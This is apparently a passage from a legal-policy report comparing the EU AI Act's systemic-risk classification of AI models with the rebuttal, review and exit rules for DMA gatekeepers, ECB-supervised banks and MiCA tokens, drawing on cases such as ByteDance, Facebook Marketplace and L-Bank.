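Under the Digital Services Act, a large platform cannot argue that it is harmless, because the number of users is itself the legal condition. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), from the same year, works more like the AI Act. Meeting its numerical thresholds only creates a presumption, which the company may try to rebut, and the Commission decides. The Commission took some of the wording of its AI Act guidelines from the DMA.

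The DMA is meant to keep digital markets fair and open to competitors. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. These "core platform services" include search engines, social networks, app stores and online marketplaces. A gatekeeper must, for example, get users' consent before it combines their personal data from different services.

### Requirements and thresholds

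Article 3(1) of the DMA (*Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) sets three non-numerical requirements for a gatekeeper. Article 3(2) adds numerical thresholds at which the law presumes that a company meets each requirement.

| Requirement | Threshold for the presumption |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and the same service in at least three member states |
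| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The duties start six months after the Commission lists the service in a designation decision. Under the AI Act, the duties apply to a provider as soon as its model exceeds the compute threshold, without any decision, and the Commission has no deadline for ruling on the provider's objections.

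Annex XIII of the AI Act also uses the figure of 10,000 business users, but counts them differently. The DMA counts businesses that were active during the year, so a seller that stops using a marketplace drops out of the next count. Annex XIII counts registered businesses to which the provider has made the model available, and some of those may never drop out of the count.

### Rebuttal in two stages

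Under Article 3(5), a company that meets the thresholds may send "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification to show that, exceptionally, it does not meet the requirements. If the arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions, the Commission may reject them straight away. If they do, it may open a market investigation, in which the company still has to prove its case.

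Microsoft's search engine Bing had enough users to meet the thresholds, but Microsoft argued that it was too small beside Google Search to be an important gateway. The Commission opened an investigation in September 2023 and decided in February 2024 not to designate Bing. The case is encouraging for providers of AI models that are behind the frontier, since Microsoft won largely by showing how far Bing was behind Google Search.

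### How "manifestly" reached the AI Act guidelines

The AI Act's legislators copied the beginning of Article 3(5) of the DMA almost word for word into Article 52(2), including "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and "exceptionally", but left out "manifestly". The Commission put that word back in paragraph 37 of its guidelines, along with other material from the DMA.

| Element | DMA | AI Act | AI Act guidelines |
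|---|---|---|---|
| Substantiated arguments, sent with the notification | Article 3(5) | Article 52(2) | Paragraph 33 |
| Arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question | Article 3(5) | Not included | Paragraph 37 |
| Company bears the burden of producing evidence | Recital 23 | Not stated in these words | Paragraph 34 |
| New decision after a substantial change in the facts | Article 4(1), in either direction | Not included; Article 52(5) has a narrower procedure for designated models | Paragraph 42, only to reverse an acceptance |

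The borrowing from the DMA is clearest in paragraph 34, where the European Commission refers to "the fulfilment of the quantitative thresholds". The plural fits the DMA, which has several such thresholds, but the AI Act has only one, for compute.

A provider could argue that legislators knew the DMA and deliberately left "manifestly" out of the AI Act. The Commission could reply that the word only describes how it will judge whether arguments are "sufficiently substantiated", which the AI Act also requires. The provider's argument is slightly stronger, because the DMA links the two terms and the AI Act keeps only "sufficiently substantiated".

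The AI Act also has no market investigation, so a test designed for the first stage of a procedure seems to decide the whole case. This could help providers, because a company that passes the test under the DMA gets an investigation it may still lose, whereas passing under paragraph 37 should remove its model from the class.

### What the court required of ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was the first to test the rebuttal rules in court. It notified the Commission on 3 July 2023, and the Commission designated it a gatekeeper on 5 September. ByteDance accepted that it met every threshold. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the required number.

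In *Bytedance v Commission* (T-1077/23), the General Court (2024) ruled on how strong a rebuttal must be. ByteDance argued that "doubts" or first-impression evidence should be enough to open a market investigation. The court instead required a company to establish "with a high degree of plausibility" that there is reason to question the presumptions, but said the Commission may not demand evidence that conclusively disproves a presumption.

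ByteDance's main arguments failed for different reasons:

- **Low EU turnover.** ByteDance's turnover was below €7.5 billion, and the Commission had dismissed this as irrelevant because the company met the alternative threshold for market value. The court found that to be a legal error, since low turnover can support a rebuttal together with other evidence. But ByteDance's other evidence was too weak for the error to change the result.
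- **Value earned in China.** ByteDance said its market value came mostly from its Asian businesses. The judges replied that it could spend that wealth on strengthening TikTok in Europe, and that it had not proved that cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this.
- **No ecosystem.** Unlike Meta or Google's parent company Alphabet, ByteDance said, it had no family of connected services that locked users in. The court held that a single service can be an important gateway. The Commission had also pointed out that TikTok had reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram without a comparable ecosystem.
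- **A challenger.** According to IRIS Merlin's *Bytedance’s action dismissed by the CJEU*, the court agreed that TikTok was a challenger in 2018, but found that it had since strengthened its position even though Meta and Alphabet had launched the competing services Reels and Shorts.

TikTok was smaller than the leading platforms but still fell under the gatekeeper rules, because a platform can be an important gateway without being the most important one. The provider of an overtaken AI model has a stronger argument against systemic-risk status, since the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

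The court also rejected a narrow view of what counts as evidence. Recital 23 of the DMA mentions only one fact that could rebut the presumption of an entrenched position, the number of years the company has met the user thresholds. The General Court pointed out that this nearly repeats the threshold itself. If companies could use nothing else, none could ever rebut the presumption, contrary to Article 3(5). The same reasoning would prevent the Commission from treating a model's compute total as conclusive evidence of its capabilities. A provider could go further and argue that a chance to rebut only while a model is new is worthless if the model was among the best at that time. That argument would extend the judgment considerably, but it would not be absurd.

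#### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice on 26 September 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 26 September 2024 by Bytedance Ltd*, 2024). It argued that the General Court had merged two tests in Article 3(5), a very demanding one for escaping designation outright and an easier one for getting an investigation (Wolters Kluwer, *Take a big basket everyone looks small*). At the hearing, the Commission's lawyer defended the "high degree of plausibility" standard (Courthouse News, *TikTok tells Europe’s top court it isn’t Big Tech royalty*).

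On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed that it dismiss ByteDance's appeal. His opinion, which Schrepel (2026) analyses in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, does not bind the judges and covers only part of the case. Biondi kept the General Court's standard and explained that arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". If they are, the Commission has to open an investigation, even though Article 3(5) uses only the word "may". The Court had not ruled when Schrepel wrote on 19 October, and judgments usually follow an opinion by several months.

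In the same opinion, Biondi called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" to describe the standard "unfortunate". This gives some support to the view that the same word in Article 52(2) does not limit how many providers can succeed. Biondi also thought that a company must send all its rebuttal evidence with its notification and can add nothing later. If the Court of Justice agrees and later reads Article 52(2) the same way, a late rebuttal for a model such as GPT-5 will have very little chance of success.

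The DMA can be strict about timing because it gives companies another route when circumstances change. The AI Act gives providers of presumed models no such route, which is a good reason not to apply Biondi's reading to them automatically. The "high degree of plausibility" standard also has little case law behind it. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase in only one, the ByteDance judgment.

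### Facebook Marketplace

Article 4(1) allows the Commission to reconsider, amend or repeal a designation "at any moment", on request or on its own initiative. It can do so only if any of the facts behind the decision has changed substantially, or if the decision was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Unlike the provider of a designated AI model, the company does not have to wait six months before making a request.

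Meta used this provision for Facebook Marketplace, where people buy and sell mostly second-hand goods. The Commission had designated it in September 2023 as a service that connects businesses with consumers. On 5 March 2024, the week its DMA duties began, Meta asked the Commission to reconsider. Shortly before, Meta had removed more than 150,000 EU sellers from the platform, according to MLex's report on the published decision.

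The Commission ended Marketplace's designation on 23 April 2025, more than 13 months after the request. Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, so the presumption that it was an important gateway no longer applied. The Commission also relied on Meta's measures against business use and its promise to keep monitoring that use. This was the first time the Commission had removed a DMA designation, as *Meta’s Marketplace to drop off EU list of ‘gatekeeper’ services* (Crofts and Hirst, 2025) had reported a few days earlier.

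Meta had also challenged the original designation in court. In June 2026 the General Court annulled it for Marketplace but upheld it for Meta's chat service Messenger. In July 2023, two months before the designation, Meta had limited how many listings each Marketplace user could publish. Digital Watch's *EU court annuls Meta Marketplace designation* explains that this removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users, and that the Commission had not properly analysed the effect. A Commission spokesperson called the ruling's impact "limited" because Marketplace was already off the list (Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026)).

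Meta won in court more than 13 months after the review had ended its duties. The judgment is still a useful warning to the AI Office that a court may annul a decision that ignores a provider's concrete evidence that its model's position has changed.

The case also shows that a gatekeeper can change its own status. Meta reduced its number of business users by removing sellers and restricting listings, and the Commission accepted the result. The provider of an AI model presumed to pose systemic risk cannot do anything similar, because the model has already been trained and the Commission does not take mitigations into account.

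### A review every three years

Under Article 4(2), the Commission must check at least every three years whether each gatekeeper still meets the requirements and whether its list of services is still right, even if the gatekeeper has not requested a review. The gatekeeper's duties continue during the review. If the Commission finds that the facts have changed, it must adopt a decision that confirms, amends or repeals the designation.

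The European Commission designated the first six gatekeepers, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, on 5 September 2023, so their first reviews were due by early September 2026. The later designations in the Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* have later deadlines, April 2027 for Apple's tablet operating system iPadOS and May 2027 for Booking.com.

These reviews test the requirements in Article 3(1), not just the thresholds. A company could therefore lose its designation while still exceeding every threshold, because its service was no longer an important gateway. The equivalent under the AI Act is a model that has fallen behind the frontier but still exceeds the compute threshold.

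### What could work for AI models

A regular review would fit the AI Act well, although three years is too long an interval. If the three-year rule had applied to GPT-4 from its release, its first review would have been due in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 was released with a score 24 points higher on Epoch AI's index. A yearly review would be more useful.

The AI Office would have more to review than the Commission's DMA staff, who had 23 services on their list after Marketplace left. Suppose that comparing a model with published benchmark scores takes two working days. For the 77 models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026, a yearly review would take

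77 × 2 = 154 working days

or less than one full-time post. For the 165 models they forecast for the end of 2028, it would take 330 days, or about one and a half posts. The Office would need longer for disputed cases, but it could reserve that time for models within, say, 20 points of the leader.

A right to request a review when the facts change would also work, but legislators could not simply copy Article 4(1), because it concerns facts "on which the designation decision was based". A model classified by presumption has no designation decision, and its status rests mainly on its compute total, which never falls. An AI version would have to apply to every model in the class and state that progress by other developers counts as a change. It would probably also need a short waiting period, since competitors release better models every few months and providers could otherwise file a new request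 each time.

The DMA's thresholds for turnover, market value and user numbers all cover a recent period, so a company has to keep meeting them for the gatekeeper presumption to continue. The AI Act's presumption rests on training compute, which describes one past event. An amendment to the AI Act could have a similar effect by giving its presumption an expiry date, after which the Commission would have to show that the model still had high-impact capabilities. With a limit of three years from release, the presumption for Llama 3.1 405B would end on 23 July 2027, ten days before Meta has to bring the model into full compliance.

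## Significant banks and crypto-assets under EU financial law

Banking supervisors have moved firms in and out of a stricter class since long before the DSA and the DMA existed. Since November 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the "significant" banks of the euro area and of the other EU countries that have joined its supervisory system. National authorities supervise the "less significant" banks under the ECB's oversight. The ECB reviews this classification every year, and its *Significance Assessment* (2025) reports 112 significant and 2,139 less significant banks going into 2026.

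Becoming significant mainly changes who supervises a bank, because most of the capital and liquidity rules are the same for significant and less significant banks. Systemic-risk status under the AI Act adds duties, so a delay in losing the status is a greater burden for an AI provider than for a bank.

### How a bank becomes significant

Article 6(4) of Regulation 1024/2013, reproduced in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume 1*, contains several criteria, and a bank normally has to meet only one:

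- **Size:** total assets above €30 billion.
- **National importance:** total assets above 20 per cent of the home country's GDP, unless they are below €5 billion. The ECB can also confirm a bank's importance after a national authority has raised it.
- **Cross-border activity:** banking subsidiaries in more than one other participating country, and a large share of assets or liabilities abroad.
- **Public aid:** a request for direct help from one of the euro area's rescue funds.
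- **Rank:** a place among the three most significant banks in the country.

The ECB can also take over supervision of any other bank when this is necessary to apply high standards consistently. In the third quarter of 2025, 16 of the 111 significant banks with comparable data had assets below €30 billion (ECB, 2025).

The size threshold for banks is a fixed number, like the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Legislators have not changed it since 2013, although prices in the euro area have risen by roughly 30 per cent. Even so, the number of banks the ECB supervises went from 115 at the start of 2021 to 112 at the start of 2026, because balance sheets usually grow by only a few per cent a year and mergers remove some banks. A fixed threshold can work for a decade or more when the quantity it measures grows this slowly.

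National importance and rank are relative criteria. A bank with unchanged assets can stop meeting the first because the economy grows, or the second because a competitor overtakes it.

A bank is classified as significant only by an ECB decision. Under Articles 44 and 45 of Regulation 468/2014, the ECB must let the bank comment, send it a reasoned decision and normally give it at least a month's notice before taking over its supervision. The ECB must take over within 12 months of the decision.

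### Three years to leave

Article 43 of the same regulation requires a review at least once a year. Under Article 47(1), the ECB "shall" end the classification if a bank has met none of the criteria for size, national importance or cross-border activity for three consecutive calendar years. A bank classified because of its rank must likewise have been outside the top three for three years. If the ECB chose to supervise a bank directly, no fixed period applies, and it must return supervision to the national authority once it reasonably considers direct supervision unnecessary.

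C.R.H., a French institution that refinances home loans, lost its significant status in this way. The ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2021) announced on 14 December 2021 that C.R.H. had met no criterion for three consecutive years, and the French authority took over its supervision on 1 January 2022. Since the yearly review uses year-end figures from the previous year, the three years were probably 2018, 2019 and 2020. The Irish bank permanent tsb lost its status for the same reason in the 2018 review, according to the ECB (2018).

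The table applies the usual timetable to two hypothetical banks that cross the €30 billion threshold in opposite directions in March 2026.

| | Bank that grows past €30 billion | Bank that shrinks below €30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end figures that count | 2026 | 2026, 2027 and 2028 |
| Yearly review | 2027 | 2029 |
| Change of supervisor | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2030 |

In this example, entry takes 21 months and exit takes 45, only because entry depends on one year-end and exit on three. Entry can also be faster, because the ECB does not have to wait for the yearly review. When the system started, the ECB explained that a bank could become significant "at any time" (The Malta Independent, 2014).

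A single year above a criterion restarts a bank's three-year count towards losing significant status. The Estonian group LHV met the criterion of national importance at the end of 2021, and the ECB took over its supervision on 1 January 2023, according to the ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2022). LHV later fell below the criterion, and the count began. At the end of 2024 its assets were again at least 20 per cent of Estonia's GDP, so the ECB (2025) stopped the count and LHV remained significant.

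The three-year rule has an exception for mergers, sales of large business units and comparable events. In July 2025 the Spanish group Unicaja sold its subsidiary Banco Europeo de Finanzas to a bank in Andorra. The ECB reclassified the subsidiary on 23 October, and national supervision began a month later, less than four months after the sale. But the ECB does not always shorten the wait. Sberbank Europe, the Austrian arm of a Russian bank, stopped meeting the cross-border criterion after the EU's resolution authority intervened in 2022. It was already in liquidation when the ECB started the three-year observation period in January 2023.

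The ECB can also keep a bank classified as significant when the original ground no longer applies. Until 2025, the Lithuanian bank Artea was classified as significant because it was one of the country's three most significant banks. The ECB then changed the ground to its power to take over a bank's supervision, presumably because Artea was no longer in the top three. The Commission could similarly use designation to keep an AI model in the systemic-risk class after other models overtake it.

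All these changes are public. Article 49 requires the ECB to publish the name of every significant bank and the legal basis for its status, along with its total assets if it qualified by size. The ECB must also name banks that meet a criterion for significance but are exempt. The Commission could take the same approach to its unpublished list of AI models with systemic risk.

### Why leaving takes longer than entering

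One reason for the wait is that changing supervisors takes work. Under Articles 43 and 48, the outgoing authority writes a report on the bank's history and risks, keeps the new one informed about open cases, and normally finishes any that are still open when the change takes effect. If a bank near €30 billion changed class every January, the two authorities would repeat this work each time.

A long wait also makes manipulation harder. A bank can shrink its balance sheet for a single reporting date by postponing some business until January, but to stay small for three year-ends it usually has to become smaller in fact. Ending ECB supervision too early is also a more serious mistake than ending it too late, because a dangerous bank could cause losses across several countries, while supervising a harmless one for two years too long wastes some staff time.

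These reasons apply only partly to AI models. The AI Office would still supervise the provider's remaining duties, so no other authority would have to take over. An unmodified model cannot grow again as a bank can, and independent tests guard against manipulation better than a long wait. The strongest reason for caution is that removing the status too early could do more harm than removing it too late. This justifies some delay for models with a dangerous speciality, but much less for one that is behind in everything.

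Three years would be far too long. If a model had to be at least 20 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index at three consecutive year-ends, Llama 3.1 405B would meet the test at the end of 2025, 2026 and 2027, since it was already 22 points behind GPT-5 in August 2025. On the ECB's timetable, it would leave the systemic-risk class on 1 January 2029, four and a half years after its release and 17 months after Meta first has to bring it into full compliance.

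### L-Bank and the exception for particular circumstances

A bank that meets a criterion for significance can still avoid being classified as significant if "particular circumstances" justify it. Article 70 of Regulation 468/2014 defines these as specific facts that make the classification "inappropriate" in view of the law's aims, and it requires a strict interpretation. Article 71 requires the ECB to assess each bank individually and does not allow it to exempt whole categories.

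Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg (L-Bank), a development bank wholly owned by the German state of Baden-Württemberg, tested this exception. The ECB's *List of supervised entities* (2018) put its assets at €75–100 billion, well over twice the threshold. The ECB classified it as significant in September 2014. L-Bank argued that it was a low-risk bank that could practically never become insolvent, so German supervision was enough to protect financial stability.

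The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed L-Bank's case (T-122/15) in May 2017. *The General Court dismisses the action brought by the Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (General Court of the European Union, 2017) explains that a bank has to show that national authorities are "better able" than the ECB to achieve the law's aims. L-Bank had tried to show only that they could achieve those aims well enough.

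L-Bank appealed (C-450/17 P), arguing that national supervision should suffice if it worked at least as well as the ECB's, and that the lower court had demanded proof no bank could provide. In *Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both arguments. It found nothing in the test that made proof impossible. L-Bank had offered only a general statement about the variety of laws and authorities it dealt with, and only late in the first case, which the Court called "manifestly insufficient".

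Other banks have obtained the exception. In its *2020 Significance assessment review*, the ECB reclassified Dexia, a Franco-Belgian group that was winding down, as less significant although it still met the size criterion. A year later the ECB did the same for Eurex Clearing, a German clearing house with a banking licence. The ECB did not explain either decision in its announcements, but neither company was an ordinary bank. The exception lasts only while the circumstances justifying it still exist, which the ECB must check at least once a year.

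The Commission could cite L-Bank to support a strict reading of "exceptionally" in Article 52(2) of the AI Act. If it also borrowed the ban on exempting categories, a provider could not succeed merely because its model was one of many behind the frontier. However, the banking regulation expressly contains both restrictions, and the AI Act contains neither. L-Bank also had to show that a different supervisor would do better, which is a much more unusual thing to prove than that a model is no longer among the most advanced. A bank that shrinks can also lose its significant status under the three-year rule, while the provider of a presumed AI model has no such alternative.

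The case also shows how useful an internal review can be. On 6 October 2014, L-Bank asked the ECB's Administrative Board of Review to examine the classification, and it received the Board's opinion by 20 November, while the two court cases took more than four years. The AI Act has no comparable board.

L-Bank left the class anyway in 2019, the year it lost its final appeal. The EU had amended its banking rules to exclude certain development banks from the ECB's remit, so the ECB stopped supervising L-Bank and two other German institutions. Legislators removed a whole category of banks, which the ECB could not have exempted as a category. Raising the compute threshold would have a similar effect for AI models.

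### Crypto-assets: a yearly reassessment

The EU's 2023 Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has a shorter process for removing significant status. The crypto-assets it covers include asset-referenced tokens, which are meant to keep a stable value by reference to something such as gold or a basket of currencies. National authorities supervise most issuers, but the European Banking Authority (EBA) takes over supervision if it classifies a token as significant. The issuer then also faces stricter liquidity and capital rules.

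Under Article 43 of MiCA, a token must meet at least three of seven criteria to be classified as significant. The criteria include having more than 10 million holders, a value above €5 billion, and an issuer that is a gatekeeper under the DMA. The EBA must reassess every significant token once a year. If a token no longer qualifies, the EBA hears the issuer and decides within 60 working days of sending out its draft decision. Supervision then returns to the national authority within another 20 working days.

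MiCA therefore has no three-year wait. It is also more cautious about classifying tokens as significant. A token must meet three criteria either in the first report after its authorisation or in two consecutive reports, which national authorities send at least twice a year. Checking twice reduces the risk of repeated changes in status without keeping tokens in the class for years. The AI Act could not easily require two checks for new models, because it aims to supervise them from the start, but yearly reassessment and a fixed time for the decision would suit old models.

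### Global banks: scores that fall when others grow

The closest parallel to an AI model that has fallen behind the frontier is a global systemically important bank, one whose failure could damage the world's financial system. Seven of the ECB's significant banks were in this group in the third quarter of 2025. Article 131 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive requires these banks to hold extra capital and requires authorities to review their status every year.

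The method comes from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. It uses indicators in five equally weighted areas: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, complexity and cross-border activity. For each indicator, a bank's score is its share of the total for a worldwide sample of large banks:

indicator score = (bank's amount / total for the sample) × 10,000

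A bank with an overall score of 130 or more enters the lowest category and needs extra capital of 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. At 230 it moves up a category and needs 1.5 per cent. Suppose that a bank scores 236 and does exactly the same amount of business a year later, while every total grows by 4 per cent. Its new score is

236 / 1.04 ≈ 227

and it drops a category because other banks have grown. A bank that stood still at 180 would leave the group entirely after a little over eight years of such growth. The AI frontier moves much faster. GPT-5 went from the front of Epoch AI's index to 24 points behind in 15 months.

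Under the Basel standard, a bank's higher capital requirement ends as soon as its score falls, unless the national authority delays this, so slow exit is not a general rule of financial law. A bank whose score rises gets about a year to comply, because raising capital takes time. Authorities can also use their judgement to put a bank in a higher category than its score indicates, or to include a bank that scores below the cut-off.

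The objection that Hacker and colleagues make for AI models also applies to scoring banks relative to each other. A bank that has not changed could do as much damage as before, even if others are now larger. The US Federal Reserve responded to this kind of concern in 2015 by adding a second score, with totals fixed at their 2012–2013 average, and applying whichever method required more capital. Fixed totals prevent a bank's score from falling just because others grow, but they also let ordinary economic growth push every score up. A fixed capability standard for AI models would have the same drawback much sooner.

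### What a yearly score for AI models would need

To score AI models against each other every year, the AI Office would need comparable data. Large banks report the same types of figures for the same date on standard forms, but AI developers choose their own tests and differ in the tools and number of attempts they allow. The Office would have to standardise the tests, tools and number of attempts, then rerun the tests on old models. It would also need a rule for refusals, so that an old model does not appear to be ahead just because the leading models decline a task.

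The index would also need to stay stable while its tests change. AI benchmarks soon become too easy, whereas bank indicators can stay the same for years. With a cut-off of 25 points, Mistral Large 4 would have left the class in October 2026 just because Artificial Analysis revised its index, which widened the model's gap to Claude Opus 5.5 from 20 points to 33. The Office could prevent this by calculating both versions in a changeover year and removing from the class only models that fall below the cut-off on both.

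Finally, someone has to choose the cut-off and what to measure it from. The Basel Committee's 130 is a judgement about which banks to include, and any number for AI would be one too. Measuring from the single best model is simple but makes the standard jump with each surprising release. Suppose that the five best models score 174, 170, 168, 167 and 166, an average of 169. If a new model scores 184, the top score rises by 10 points, but the average of the new top five rises only to

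(184 + 174 + 170 + 168 + 167) / 5 = 172.6

or by 3.6 points. An average also fits the Act's definition slightly better, because Article 3(64) refers to the most advanced "models" in the plural. The Office might count only one model per developer, so that a company could not push its competitors' models out of the class by releasing several versions of the same one.
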